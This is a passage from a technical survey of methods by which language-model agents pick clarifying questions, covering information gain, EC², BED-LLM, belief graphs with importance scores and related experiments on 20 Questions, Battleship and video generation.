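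Their worst case for information gain amounts to this puzzle. A user has one of 1,024 products in mind, and ten yes-or-no questions each ask about one binary digit of the product's number. The user answers either all ten truthfully or all ten falsely, with equal probability, and an eleventh question reveals which. An agent that asks all eleven always finds the product, but no single answer gives any information about the product by itself. Asking "Is it product 17?", which the user always answers truthfully, gains 0.011 bits. An agent that always picks the question with the highest immediate gain therefore goes through the products one at a time and needs about 512 questions on average.

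With n equally likely hypotheses (2,048 in the puzzle), choosing one question at a time can take at least n / (4 log₂ n) times as many questions as the best plan. Golovin, Krause and Ray prove this for every one-step rule, including value of information, that depends only on how an answer would change the probabilities of the groups. The Ann and Bob example is the smallest version of the puzzle, with one binary digit to find.

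Measuring uncertainty over individual hypotheses instead of groups solves this puzzle but fails on others. Suppose the agent can ask about any product by number and only needs to know whether the user wants product 1,024. Asking about that product would be enough. But if θ is the exact product, all 1,024 questions have the same information gain, so the agent may ask about roughly half the products before it finishes.

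Both kinds of unreliable answer can occur in real conversations, but only errors that are linked across questions create the trap. If errors are independent given the user's goal, two questions that are uninformative separately are also uninformative together. If errors are also independent each time the user answers the same question, the agent can repeat questions until it is nearly sure of the answers, although few users would put up with that.

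### Scoring the pairs that still need separating

Golovin, Krause and Ray propose a different one-step score, called EC² (for "equivalence class edge cutting"). It works as follows:

1. Link every two hypotheses that belong to different groups.
2. Give each link a weight equal to the product of their probabilities.
3. Ask the question whose answer is expected to remove the most weight per unit of cost. An answer removes a link when it rules out either end.
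4. Repeat until no links remain.

Ann and Bob's locations have four combinations, each with a probability of 0.25. Two put them in the same city and two don't, which makes four links, each with a weight of 0.0625. If Ann says "London", only one link remains, between Bob in London and Bob in Paris. Asking Ann removes three quarters of the weight, even though her answer gives no information about the target, and asking Bob removes the rest. In the product puzzle, EC² needs only eleven questions.

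The score is adaptively submodular, so the agent is guaranteed to need at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan. p_min is the probability of the least likely hypothesis, including its pattern of errors.

That guarantee concerns the number of questions needed to be certain, so it doesn't help an agent limited to two. EC² also makes the wrong choice when the colleague is available. The colleague's answer leaves a weight of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, compared with 0.0625 after Ann's, so the agent asks the colleague first and needs three questions in total. A question with a purely random answer, such as the one about the fun party, would also leave 0.0625 and score as well as asking Ann. EC² shares some of volume removal's weakness because it counts ruling out error patterns as progress.

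When there are too many error patterns to list, a faster approximation called EffECXtive uses only the probabilities of the groups, so the bad worst case applies to it too. Golovin, Krause and Ray tested it by choosing pairs of gambles to identify which of four economic theories governed simulated people's choices. In 1,000 simulations with known parameters, EffECXtive did better than information gain, which did better than random questions. Choosing questions by value of information or by answer entropy did worse than choosing at random. When the parameters were uncertain, information gain did marginally better than EffECXtive. Information gain's worst case is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on this task.

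### Looking several turns ahead

An agent can avoid this problem by simulating in advance each candidate question, its possible answers, and the questions that could follow. At the end of each simulated conversation, it calculates how far its uncertainty would have fallen since the start. It then works backwards, averaging over the answers to each question and choosing the best question after each answer.

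If the agent looks two turns ahead, asking Ann scores 1 bit because the best follow-up is to ask Bob. Asking the colleague still scores 0.278. But if the agent had to learn whether an even number of three people are in London, answers from two of them would reveal nothing about that, and the agent would need to look three turns ahead.

The computation needed to plan ahead grows exponentially with the number of turns. With M candidate questions per turn, K possible answers to each and D turns, the tree has about (M × K)^D branches. For 15 questions with two answers each, that is 30 branches for one turn, 900 for two and 27,000 for three. If a language model took one second per branch, three turns would take seven and a half hours of computing.

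Uncertainty of Thoughts (Hu et al., 2024) builds such a tree for a language model. It looks for yes-or-no questions that quickly divide the possible goals, and each answer eliminates every goal it contradicts. This works when answers are clear, but one misleading answer can permanently eliminate the right goal.

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) assigns probabilities to goals instead of eliminating them. A language model writes three candidate questions and estimates how likely each answer would be under each goal. The system softens these estimates, so when an answer contradicts a goal, that goal's weight relative to goals that fit the answer falls to 0.3 of its previous value, not to zero. The system then plans two turns ahead, which produces about 36 branches. The probability of an answer depends only on the goal and the question, so the system can store and reuse it elsewhere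 in the tree. It stops asking when one goal reaches 80% probability or it runs out of questions.

Arnould and colleagues tested the system on 20 Questions, with 111 possible items, and on 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each. DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat both asked and answered the questions. The table shows how often each method found the right answer. "Prompted choice" means the model picked its own questions without calculating a score.

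| Method | 20 Questions | Murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted choice | 57.7% | 27.6% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | 29.0% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, softened | 90.1% | 33.0% |
| CA-BED, yes-or-no questions | 82.9% | 46.0% |
| CA-BED, multiple-choice questions | 89.2% | 38.0% |

CA-BED with yes-or-no questions beat prompted choice by an average of 21.8 percentage points. Its conversations were 1.8 turns longer, but the conference abstract of *CA-BED* reports a 10.25% reduction in length. Multiple-choice questions helped in 20 Questions, where they cut the average conversation from 12.8 turns to 8.8, but hurt in the mysteries because the model struggled to write answers that didn't overlap.

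The results don't show how much the lookahead contributed, since Arnould and colleagues didn't test a version that planned only one turn. Uncertainty of Thoughts looked equally far ahead and barely improved on prompted choice until Arnould and colleagues softened its updates and let it stop at 80%. Handling doubtful answers well seems to have mattered more than planning in 20 Questions. Choudhury and colleagues score only the next question and beat prompted choice by an average of 37.4 points in their own games of 20 Questions. The two gains aren't comparable because the models and items differed, but a large improvement evidently doesn't require lookahead.

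Arnould and colleagues also gave the finished mystery conversations to a stronger reasoning model and asked it for the answer. It solved 94.9% of the mysteries from the prompted-choice conversations but only 43.0% from CA-BED's. They suggest this is because prompted choice often guesses an answer outright and the reply then confirms it. Even so, a lack of information in the conversations can't simply explain prompted choice's low success rate in the mysteries.

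### Planning before the conversation starts

Deep Adaptive Design, published by Foster, Ivanova and colleagues in 2021, does the expensive planning in advance. It trains a neural network, called a policy, that takes the conversation so far and returns the next experiment. During training, a program repeatedly draws a goal θ₀ from the prior, simulates a whole experiment h of T steps, and scores it by

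log₂ [ p(h | θ₀) / ( (1/(L + 1)) Σ p(h | θₗ) ) ]

The sum runs over θ₀ and L other goals drawn from the prior. The score is high if the results are much more probable under the true goal than under the others. Including θ₀ in the average makes the expected score a lower bound on the total information gain, whereas nested Monte Carlo overestimates the gain. Training adjusts the policy to raise this score. Once trained, the network chooses each experiment in a fraction of a second, without building a tree or recalculating the belief.

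Because the score covers all T steps, it includes the benefit of an early question that becomes useful only later. A policy that maximised the total gain from two questions would ask Ann and then Bob, even with the colleague available.

The original method learns by making small changes to each experiment, so it suits doses and positions better than sentences. It also needs a formula for the probability of each result. A follow-up by Ivanova and colleagues in the same year needs only a simulator that can produce results. In 2022, Blau and colleagues used reinforcement learning to handle choices from a fixed list. Extending such a policy to free-form questions means training a language model to ask them, which a later section covers.

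A policy trained in advance also depends on the prior used in training. If no simulated user had a nut allergy, training would not have taught the policy to ask about one. Step-DAD, from 2025, partly addresses this problem by training the policy further during the experiment, using the results so far, which requires more computation between questions.

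## Estimating information gain with a language model

BED-LLM plans only one question ahead, but it needs neither a fixed list of questions nor special training. An ordinary language model generates the possible goals, the candidate questions and the predicted answers, and a short program uses those answers to calculate each question's expected information gain. Choudhury and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 and tested it mainly on 20 Questions.

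### One turn of BED-LLM

Suppose the agent has to identify a famous person and has already learned that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. It then goes through these steps:

1. The model lists up to 15 people who fit the answers so far. The prompt asks for a varied list. Names from the previous turn stay on the list if they fit the latest answer.
2. For each new name, the model goes back over the earlier questions and estimates how likely the user's answer would be if that person were the target. The agent drops a name if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. If too few names remain, it asks for more, and then gives all the surviving names equal probability.
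3. The model reads the names and writes 15 yes-or-no questions that should divide them into roughly equal groups.
4. For every pair of a name and a question, the model gives the probability of each answer.
5. The program calculates the expected information gain of each question.
6. The agent asks the question with the highest gain and adds the answer to the conversation.

When only one name is left, the agent asks whether that person is the target.

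With 15 names and 15 questions, the fourth step takes 225 predictions per turn, or 4,500 in a game of 20 turns. By the eleventh question, the second step can add as many as 150 checks, one for each pairing of 15 new names with the ten earlier answers.

Fifteen goals is a small sample, but the agent only needs to rank the questions, not calculate their exact gains. In one turn of one game, Choudhury and colleagues found that five questions ranked in the same order with ten sampled names as with 85. A larger sample wouldn't help if the model never generates the right name.

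### The score, with numbers

The program uses the estimator that the fourth section described for questions with few possible answers:

EIG(q) ≈ H[p̂(y)] − (1/N) Σₙ H[p(y | θₙ, q)]

where p̂(y) is the average of the predicted probabilities for answer y over the N sampled goals.

The second section compared a question about being European with one about thrash metal and death metal. Choudhury and colleagues give only the totals for each question, but the following made-up predictions for five people reproduce them:

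| | "Is this person European?" | "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 2% yes | 25% yes |
| Steve Irwin | 2% yes | 30% yes |
| Hugh Laurie | 98% yes | 35% yes |
| Banksy | 95% yes | 40% yes |
| Elvis Presley | 2% yes | 25% yes |
| Average prediction | 39.8% yes | 31% yes |
| Answer entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Average entropy for a known person (bits) | 0.17 | 0.88 |
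| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The model assigns each person a probability of being European that is close to 0 or 1, so the answer to that question would make some names much more probable than others. Its probabilities that each person likes metal are far from 0 and 1 and similar for all five, so either answer would leave the names about as probable as before.

The paper's illustration includes three other candidate questions. "Was this person born in Antarctica?" yields almost no information because the answer is "no" for everyone on the list. "Was this person born in the 19th century?" also yields almost none, because the agent already knows the answer. "Is this person an artist?" has an answer entropy of 0.56 bits, of which 0.41 would remain if the agent knew who the person was, so its expected information gain is 0.15 bits.

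Both terms use the same predictions, so an agent that ranks questions by answer entropy alone makes as many model calls as one that also subtracts the second term.

### Why the agent measures uncertainty over answers

The agent could reverse the order by having the model predict the user's answer first and then list the goals that fit it. The agent would then measure how uncertain the model was about those goals. As the fourth section explained, the two orders give different results with a language model.

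Either way, the agent needs only samples from one distribution but actual probabilities from the other. BED-LLM samples the goals, because language models can produce plausible samples even of long and complicated texts, and uses probabilities for the answers, which are simpler. Choudhury and colleagues expect the reverse to work better when the goal is simple and the answers are complex.

The reverse order also distorts the comparison between questions. The agent's belief before asking should be the same whichever question it is considering. But if the model lists goals only after simulating an answer, the agent has to reconstruct that belief by averaging over the simulated answers. The result differs from question to question, and a question may score well only because the belief reconstructed for it was more uncertain.

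### Why the agent has to filter its beliefs

Language models are poor at generating the full range of answers that are still possible. Choudhury and colleagues gave a model two answered questions about a famous person and asked it 200 separate times for a random person who fitted the answers. Although they told it to avoid the most obvious celebrities, most of the samples were of a few very famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. An agent that used these samples to represent its beliefs would ask questions that distinguish between those few people. Asking for all the names in one list helps, because the model then generates each name with the earlier ones in its context.

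The lists also include people who contradict earlier answers. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the person was male and was often associated with civil rights or social justice. Its next 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The filter removed both because "yes" would be a very unlikely answer to "Is the person male?" for either of them.

Without the filter, calculating information gain can give worse results than prompted choice, which doesn't calculate it. Choudhury and colleagues tested an unfiltered version with six models on three categories of target. It found the target less often than prompted choice in 11 of the 18 combinations. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, the unfiltered version identified 18% of animals, compared with 44% for prompted choice and 88% for the full method.

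However, a small change in an answer's probability can determine whether the filter keeps or discards a possibility. Suppose the cake agent asks a forgetful host about allergies, and the host says "no". If a host with an allergic guest would forget 15% of the time, the agent discards every nut-free cake. If such a host would forget 25% of the time, the agent keeps every nut-free cake on its list and gives each the same probability as any other cake. Bayes' rule would give similar results in both cases, lowering the probability of an allergy from 10% to 1.6% in the first and 2.7% in the second.

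### Results on 20 Questions

The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. Each played 100 games in each of three categories: animals, celebrities and things. The agent was told the category but never saw the list of targets. In the main tests, another copy of the same model answered the questions. This copy was told the target but saw only one question at a time.

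These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B, with the time each method took to play all 100 animal games. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted choice | 45% | 32% | 32% | 26 min |
| Prompted choice after written reasoning | 51% | 48% | 46% | 35 min |
| Prompted choice from BED-LLM's candidates | 61% | 39% | 40% | 45 min |
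| Balanced splitting | 87% | 56% | 51% | 2 h 31 min |
| Answer entropy | 85% | 59% | 51% | 2 h 46 min |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 46% | 26% | 24% | 3 h 11 min |
| BED-LLM with uncertainty over goals | 68% | 34% | 39% | 41 h 14 min |
| BED-LLM | 95% | 84% | 62% | 2 h 29 min |

*Balanced splitting* assumes that answers are noiseless and picks the question that divides the sampled goals most evenly. The answer entropy version keeps BED-LLM's predicted probabilities but omits the second term of the score.

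Ordinary prompted choice lacks BED-LLM's filter and list of candidate questions as well as its explicit calculation, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the calculation. When the model had the filter and picked from BED-LLM's candidates by its own judgement, it still identified only 61% of the animals, so most of the 50-point gap between prompted choice and BED-LLM comes from the explicit calculation. With celebrities and things, picking from the candidates was worse than having the model reason in writing and then compose its own question.

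Most of the improvement doesn't require the full formula. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and category, balanced splitting beat prompted choice by 25 percentage points, and BED-LLM beat balanced splitting by another 15. (These add up to slightly more than the paper's reported average of 37.4 points.) The answer entropy version differs from BED-LLM only in leaving out the second term, which lowered the results by an average of 13 points. The loss was about 20 points for celebrities and about 10 for the other two categories, perhaps because more questions about people have uncertain answers even when the person is known.

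BED-LLM took more than five times as long as prompted choice, but no longer than balanced splitting. When Choudhury and colleagues let Qwen2.5-72B continue to 50 questions, the gap between BED-LLM and the other methods narrowed as they caught up on the easier targets, but BED-LLM stayed ahead at every turn.

Another design choice was to predict answers from the goal and the question alone, without the rest of the conversation. Including the conversation lowered success in 13 of 15 combinations, though often by only a few points. If the goal is known, earlier answers usually add nothing and may distract the model. They could help if θ left out something relevant. For example, if θ covered only the flavour of a cake, an earlier answer about a guest's allergy would help predict the answer to a question about nuts.

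### Film preferences and unfamiliar answerers

The film test lacks two advantages of 20 Questions, where the target is a single word or name and most sensible questions about it have clear answers. In the film test, the hidden target is one of 200 profiles, each a paragraph describing a real person's taste that OpenAI's o3 model wrote from their film ratings. The agent could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above". At each turn it compared eight candidate questions using a sample of about five possible profiles, which took about 40 predictions.

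After each answer, the agent recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher average ratings than those from prompted choice. The improvement was smaller than in 20 Questions, partly because prompted choice was already fairly good at this task. Ranking questions by answer entropy gave no improvement over prompted choice, because it can favour irrelevant questions, such as one about the user's taste in ice cream.

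When the agent questions a copy of its own model, the answers probably match its predictions unusually well. Choudhury and colleagues therefore repeated both tests with a different model as the answerer. BED-LLM kept its advantage in 20 Questions, and in the film test the advantage was clearest when the two models came from different families. This is some evidence that the method still works when the agent predicts answers imperfectly. However, no people took part in these tests, and a person's answers might differ from the agent's predictions more than another language model's do.

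### Splitting possible solutions evenly

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, developed a form of balanced splitting for incomplete requests, in which the possible goals are solutions to the user's task. They argue that a language model is better at producing solutions than at judging questions, probably because its training data contain few clarifying questions. Their agent therefore samples solutions that meet the stated requirements and works out how each candidate question would divide them.

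The method suits programming, where an agent can replace predicted answers with real ones. The agent's question is a test case, and running each sampled program on it shows exactly what that program would do. Kobalczyk and colleagues use the request "Write a function to search for an item in a list" as an example, with four programs that a model might write. Two tests on these programs show how the count works:

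| Sampled program | Search for 7 in [5, 7, 7] | Search for 7 in [5] |
|---|---|---|
| Says whether the item is present | True | False |
| Gives its position, or "None" if absent | 1 | None |
| Gives its position, with no provision for absence | 1 | Error |
| Gives every position | [1, 2] | Empty list |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 1.5 | 2 |

If the four programs are equally likely, asking the user what should happen when the item is missing gains 2 bits, because the answer identifies the right program. The agent could instead ask the user to confirm or reject a single result, such as position 1 (counting from zero) in the first test. That question is easier to answer but gains at most 1 bit.

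Kobalczyk and colleagues tried both kinds of question on 48 programming tasks from two standard benchmarks, with four questions per task. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Each model then wrote new programs, and the experimenters counted how many passed hidden tests. Choosing questions by how they split the sampled programs led to more correct programs than using the model's own first question. Open-ended questions could be more informative than questions with two possible answers. The improvement may not come entirely from learning what the user wanted, since worked examples help a model write correct code even when the request is already clear.

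In a separate test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini had ten questions to identify each of 15 animals. The agent sampled 20 animals and picked from five candidate questions. Weighting the animals equally worked clearly better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities, which is further evidence that those probabilities are a poor prior. Filtering out animals that contradicted earlier answers also became more important as the conversation went on, because the model suggested more of them.

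### Running questions as programs

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people in a game called *Collaborative Battleship*. One player, the captain, looks for four ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. A partner, the spotter, can see the ships and answers yes-or-no questions about them. The captain may ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots.

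Their agent keeps a weighted sample of possible boards, since there are about a billion in total. A language model writes up to ten candidate questions and translates each into a short Python program that returns "yes" or "no" for any board. The agent runs the program on every sampled board and adds up the weights of those that return "yes". If this share is p, and the spotter gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the expected information gain is

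EIG(q) = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability x of "yes". With ε = 0.1, a question that splits the boards evenly gains 0.531 bits, the most that any question can. A question with p = 0.1 gains 0.211 bits, the same as the earlier question about dietary restrictions, which has the same probabilities.

After each answer, the agent multiplies the weight of every board consistent with the answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1. A wrong answer therefore lowers the true board's weight without ruling it out, whereas BED-LLM's filter can eliminate the true goal.

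Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Grand and colleagues then had three models play as captain on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as the spotter. They scored each captain's targeting from 0 to 1, rewarding both finding the ships and not wasting shots. Llama-4-Scout scored 0.367 unaided and 0.764 with the full method. GPT-4o improved from 0.450 to 0.782, and GPT-5 scored 0.716 unaided. Llama-4-Scout with the full method beat the human players in about 82% of comparisons between separate games on the same board. It beat unaided GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

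Choosing questions by information gain almost eliminated those that could teach the agent nothing, which had made up 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions. But it raised the targeting scores of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o by less than 0.03, because the models still chose their own shots and made poor use of what they had learned. Scores improved much more when the agent also used its weighted boards to decide where to fire, and asked a question only if the answer would improve its next shot enough. An agent that asks excellent questions may therefore still serve its user badly if it then acts on a vague impression of the conversation.

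The method depends on a program that generates possible boards, which is easy to write for Battleship, but an equivalent program is not easy to write for most tasks people give an agent. Questions are also harder to translate into code when their wording is loose. When a human captain asked "Is red close to green?", the human spotter said no, but the researchers who checked the answers all said yes. A program has to apply one definition of "close" to every board.

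### Features for a conventional preference model

Handa and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, use the language model for less. According to Choudhury and colleagues, it supplies the features that describe the options, and a conventional statistical model handles the probabilities. That model is a linear Bradley–Terry model, which scores each option by a weighted sum of its features and predicts choices from the difference in scores:

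p(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The hidden goal θ is the set of weights. Suppose the language model describes cakes by how fruity and how rich they are, and that lemon is purely fruity and chocolate purely rich. A user who gives fruitiness a weight of 2 and richness a weight of 1 then chooses lemon over chocolate 73% of the time. The agent also learns something from their choice about how much they like strawberry, which is fruity too.

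Bayes' rule can update the weights without prompting the language model for an updated belief, so the belief doesn't collapse onto a few candidates or lose information from earlier answers. However, the approach covers a narrower range of goals. If none of the features concerns nuts, for example, no comparison between cakes can reveal a nut allergy. Choudhury and colleagues consider the approach a good choice for well-defined problems, but note that it applies only to learning preferences.

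### Smaller and newer models

The models in the BED-LLM paper all date from 2024, and later tests have been less favourable. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, ran a new implementation on two smaller models, using the same 100 animals and a list of 100 plants:

| Model and category | Prompted choice | BED-LLM |
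|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, animals | 7.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plants | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, animals | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, plants | 11.8% | 21.0% |

BED-LLM did better in three of the four cases, but on animals it made the larger model worse. These rates are also far below the 63% that Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the size of the smaller model, achieved on animals in the original tests. Two differences in the rules may explain part of the gap. Hartmann and colleagues had the much larger Qwen2.5-72B answer the questions, so its answers probably matched the small models' predictions less well. They also counted a success only if the agent named the target in one of its 20 questions, whereas Choudhury and colleagues gave credit for a best guess extracted separately after each turn.

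In October 2026, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues tested BED-LLM in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* with Gemma-4-E4B, a small model that can reason in writing before it asks a question. BED-LLM did only modestly better than prompted choice with this reasoning, and in some categories it did worse than prompted choice without reasoning. Kriz and colleagues suggest that the method is limited by how well the model can estimate which goals are possible and how a user would answer. BED-LLM also took about 40 minutes per game, compared with 39 seconds for a model they had trained to ask informative questions.

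Strong models may already ask good questions unaided, and so have less to gain. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that splitting solutions helped GPT-4o-mini less than it helped the weaker GPT-3.5. In the Battleship tests, Grand and colleagues found that GPT-5 asked more informative questions when it chose them by calculated gain, but did not play significantly better. They suggest that it may already use effective strategies. BED-LLM's original results show no such trend. On animals, it improved on prompted choice by 55 points with Llama-3.1-8B and by 48 with the much stronger GPT-4o. On things, it improved by 16 points with Llama-3.1-8B and by 30 with GPT-4o.

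## Scores that multiply uncertainty by importance

BED-LLM makes more than 200 predictions per turn to estimate how each possible user would answer each question. An approach that needs less computation has a language model list the undecided details, with a probability for each option and a number for how much each detail matters. The agent multiplies each detail's uncertainty by its importance and asks about the detail with the highest product, without predicting any answers. The importance numbers also let the agent consider the stakes, which information gain doesn't measure.

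### The belief graph

One of the three picture-drawing agents that Hahn and colleagues built works this way. A language model reads the user's prompt and writes a *belief graph*, which the user can inspect and edit. It contains:

- entities, the things that might be in the picture, each with a probability of appearing (the fork in the breakfast picture had a 35% chance);
- attributes of those entities, such as colour or material, each with several options and their probabilities;
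- relations between entities, such as where one stands relative to another, also with options and probabilities.

The language model also gives every entity, attribute and relation an *importance score* (IS) between 0 and 1. For an attribute a of an entity e, the agent computes

score = IS(e) · IS(a) · P(e) · Ent(c)

P(e) is the probability that the entity appears, and Ent(c) is the entropy of the attribute's options. A relation gets a similar score from its importance and the entropy of its options.

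One of the paper's example graphs includes a coat and a facial expression. Leaving aside the factors for the entities, the products are:

| Detail | Importance | Entropy (bits) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of the coat | 0.6 | 2.17 | 1.30 |
| Expression | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| A relation the model is sure of | At least 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The relation matters most, but the agent won't ask about it because the model includes only one possibility for it, which makes its uncertainty zero. Multiplying that by importance still gives a score of zero, even if the model is wrong.

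At least 90% of the people in Hahn and colleagues' user study found the agents and their belief graphs helpful. That supports showing users the graph, but it isn't evidence for this way of choosing questions.

### What the score keeps of the theory

The entropy term equals the expected information gain if the details are independent, each question concerns one detail, and answers are noiseless. An answer then removes that detail's entropy and leaves the other details' entropy unchanged, as with the cake's flavour, so the gain is exactly Ent(c).

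The factor P(e) follows from the *chain rule* for entropy. The entropy of two unknowns together is the entropy of the first plus the average entropy the second still has once the first is known. Suppose the fork, if there is one, is equally likely to be metal or wooden. The uncertainty about whether there is a fork is 0.934 bits. If there is one, the uncertainty about its material is 1 bit. The fork exists with probability 0.35, so its material adds P(e) · Ent(c) = 0.35 · 1 = 0.35 bits on average.

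However, a user asked "Is the fork metal or wooden?" can reply that there is no fork. The answer then settles both whether there is a fork and, if so, what it is made of, for an expected gain of 1.284 bits. The formula counts only 0.35 bits, so it undervalues questions about things that may not be in the picture.

Importance stands in for the value of information. If the agent had to report probabilities for each detail, and received a logarithmic score multiplied by that detail's importance, the value of learning a detail would be exactly its importance times its entropy. For an agent that instead has to order one cake, under the losses used earlier, learning about the allergy is worth 9.6 per bit and learning the flavour 0.375 per bit, so the allergy's importance score would have to be about 26 times the flavour's. No fixed importance score can stay accurate as the agent's belief changes,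 because learning about the allergy is worth 12.4 per bit when its probability is 1% but only 2.5 per bit at 50%.

### Weights inside the entropy

An older idea puts the weights on the possible values of a detail instead of on the detail as a whole. *Weighted entropy* is

H_w = −Σ w(x) p(x) log₂ p(x)

where w(x) is the weight of the value x. *Weighted entropy* (2017) describes this weight as the value or utility of an outcome, which makes the measure depend on context in a way that Shannon's does not.

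Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*, used weighted entropy for robots that report to a human operator after a disaster. The operator wants to hear about a trapped victim but not about every pile of rubble. The robot scores each message by how much it would lower the weighted entropy of the operator's belief, and learns the weights from the operator's reactions.

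Weights on values can express preferences that a single importance score can't. If a bakery's vanilla and strawberry cakes are equally acceptable to the user, the designer can give both flavours a weight of zero. An agent that has narrowed the choice to those two then has no weighted uncertainty left, so it has no reason to ask. The drawback, as Chitnis and colleagues point out, is that weighted uncertainty is no longer the average amount of information in an outcome.

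Weighted entropy is still concave, so by DeGroot's theorem an answer can't raise it on average. But it is a poor substitute for a question's value when one mistake is very harmful. Increasing the weight on "allergy" moves the peak of weighted entropy from a 50% probability of an allergy toward 1/e, or about 37%, but never below that. The allergy question is most valuable when the probability of an allergy is 4.8%.

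### Where the score goes wrong

Suppose a language model gives the allergy an importance of 0.9 and the flavour 0.2. The allergy scores 0.9 × 0.469 = 0.42 and the flavour 0.2 × 2 = 0.40, so the agent asks about the allergy first, as it should. If the flavour's importance is above about 0.21, the agent asks about the flavour first. At 0.3, for example, the flavour scores 0.60. Few people could justify 0.2 over 0.3 for the flavour, and a language model has no better basis for the number.

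Tests on related tasks suggest that such numbers vary a lot. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models scored how important various attributes were for predicting people's responses, in several independent runs. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between the resulting rankings, is 1 if every run gives the same order and 0 if the runs don't agree at all. Its averages were between 0.25 and 0.5. Larger Llama models were generally more consistent, but the largest Qwen model was the least consistent of its family.

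*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which weights the criteria for grading a text, doesn't ask a model for weights, partly because models' ratings are inconsistent. Instead, the model judges which of two criteria matters more, and a program converts these judgements into weights, using the same fixed ratio for every pair. In the cake example, a model could easily judge that the allergy matters more than the flavour. But the designer still has to choose the ratio, and the agent asks about the allergy first only if that ratio is above 4.3. Models' comparisons also depend on which option comes first in the prompt.

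Better importance scores don't help when details are related. Suppose half of all cakes are birthday cakes, which always have candles and a written message, and the other half have neither. The candles and the message each have an entropy of 1 bit and an importance of 0.5. Delivery also has an entropy of 1 bit, but an importance of 0.6. The agent asks about delivery because its score is 0.6 and the others score 0.5, even though asking about the candles would also tell the agent whether the user wants a message.

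A better score would multiply each detail's importance by the information the answer gives about it, then add up the results for all the details. The candle question would then score 1.0 and the delivery question 0.6. But this requires probabilities for combinations of details, which a belief graph doesn't contain if it lists each attribute's options separately. Chitnis and colleagues face the same limitation. They add up the entropies of separate factors, and note that the sum assumes independence and is an upper bound on the true entropy. For the candles and the message, the sum is 2 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit.

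The agent can also repeat a question. If it asks about the flavour and the user says "I don't mind", the probabilities of the four flavours stay the same, and so does the entropy. The importance is also unchanged, so the flavour has the highest score again. Its importance should drop to zero after this reply, but the formula has no step that updates importance from answers. The agent can also repeat a question if the language model rewrites the graph after each answer and lists a settled detail under a new name, such as "topping" for what it earlier called "decoration". Designers therefore need a separate record of what the agent has already asked.

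### A test with video

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ProactGen*, adapted Hahn and colleagues' method to video. They kept the belief graph, the selection by uncertainty and importance, and the update of the prompt after each answer, but replaced the original language model, which was no longer available, with Qwen3.8-27B. A hidden reference video represented what the user wanted, and a language model that could see eight of its frames and its caption answered the questions. The table gives the average similarity between the generated and hidden videos over 500 samples:

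| Method | Questions | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0.658 |
| Uncertainty times importance | 5 | 0.662 |
| Uncertainty times importance | 15 | 0.668 |
| Prompted choice, untrained model | 1 to 5 | 0.672 |
| Model trained to ask | 1 to 5 | 0.678 |

An untrained model with 8 billion parameters, which wrote all its questions at once, did slightly better than 15 turns of asking questions with the score. Those 15 turns took 242 seconds per video, compared with about 16 seconds for the trained model. The trained model saw a rough draft of the video before asking, but the untrained one in the table saw only the prompt.

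If the score ranked questions well, the first few should help the most. Here the first five raised the similarity by 0.004 and the next ten by 0.006, so each early question was hardly more useful than each later one. The early questions helped much more on a second set of 500 videos, where Wang and colleagues measured how well the generated video matched a detailed caption of the hidden one. The first five questions raised the match from 0.198 to 0.221, and the next ten added only 0.001.

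The comparison with prompted choice doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for picking questions, because the two methods also differed in how they phrased questions and merged the answers into the prompt. Wang and colleagues didn't run a more direct test, which would choose details at random from the same belief graph.

### Importance from a solver

A program can sometimes calculate the importance scores, so that a language model doesn't have to supply them. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) does this for planning problems that users describe in words, leaving out some of the numbers. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest production plan without giving the cost of overtime. A language model translates the description into a program for an optimisation solver and guesses any missing numbers. The system identifies which numbers were guessed, asks the user about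 them, puts the answers into the program and solves it again.

It scores each question by

score(q) = ΔH(q) · (α + (1 − α)s)

ΔH(q) is the expected drop in the entropy of the missing number, s is its importance from 0 to 1, and α is 0.5. To calculate s, the system varies the number across its possible range and solves the problem again each time. How far the best achievable result moves makes up 40% of s, and the effect of a small change in the number makes up another 30%. The rest depends on whether the limits in which the number appears, such as a factory's capacity, restrict the plan, and on how much loosening them would improve the result. The system recalculates all this after every answer.

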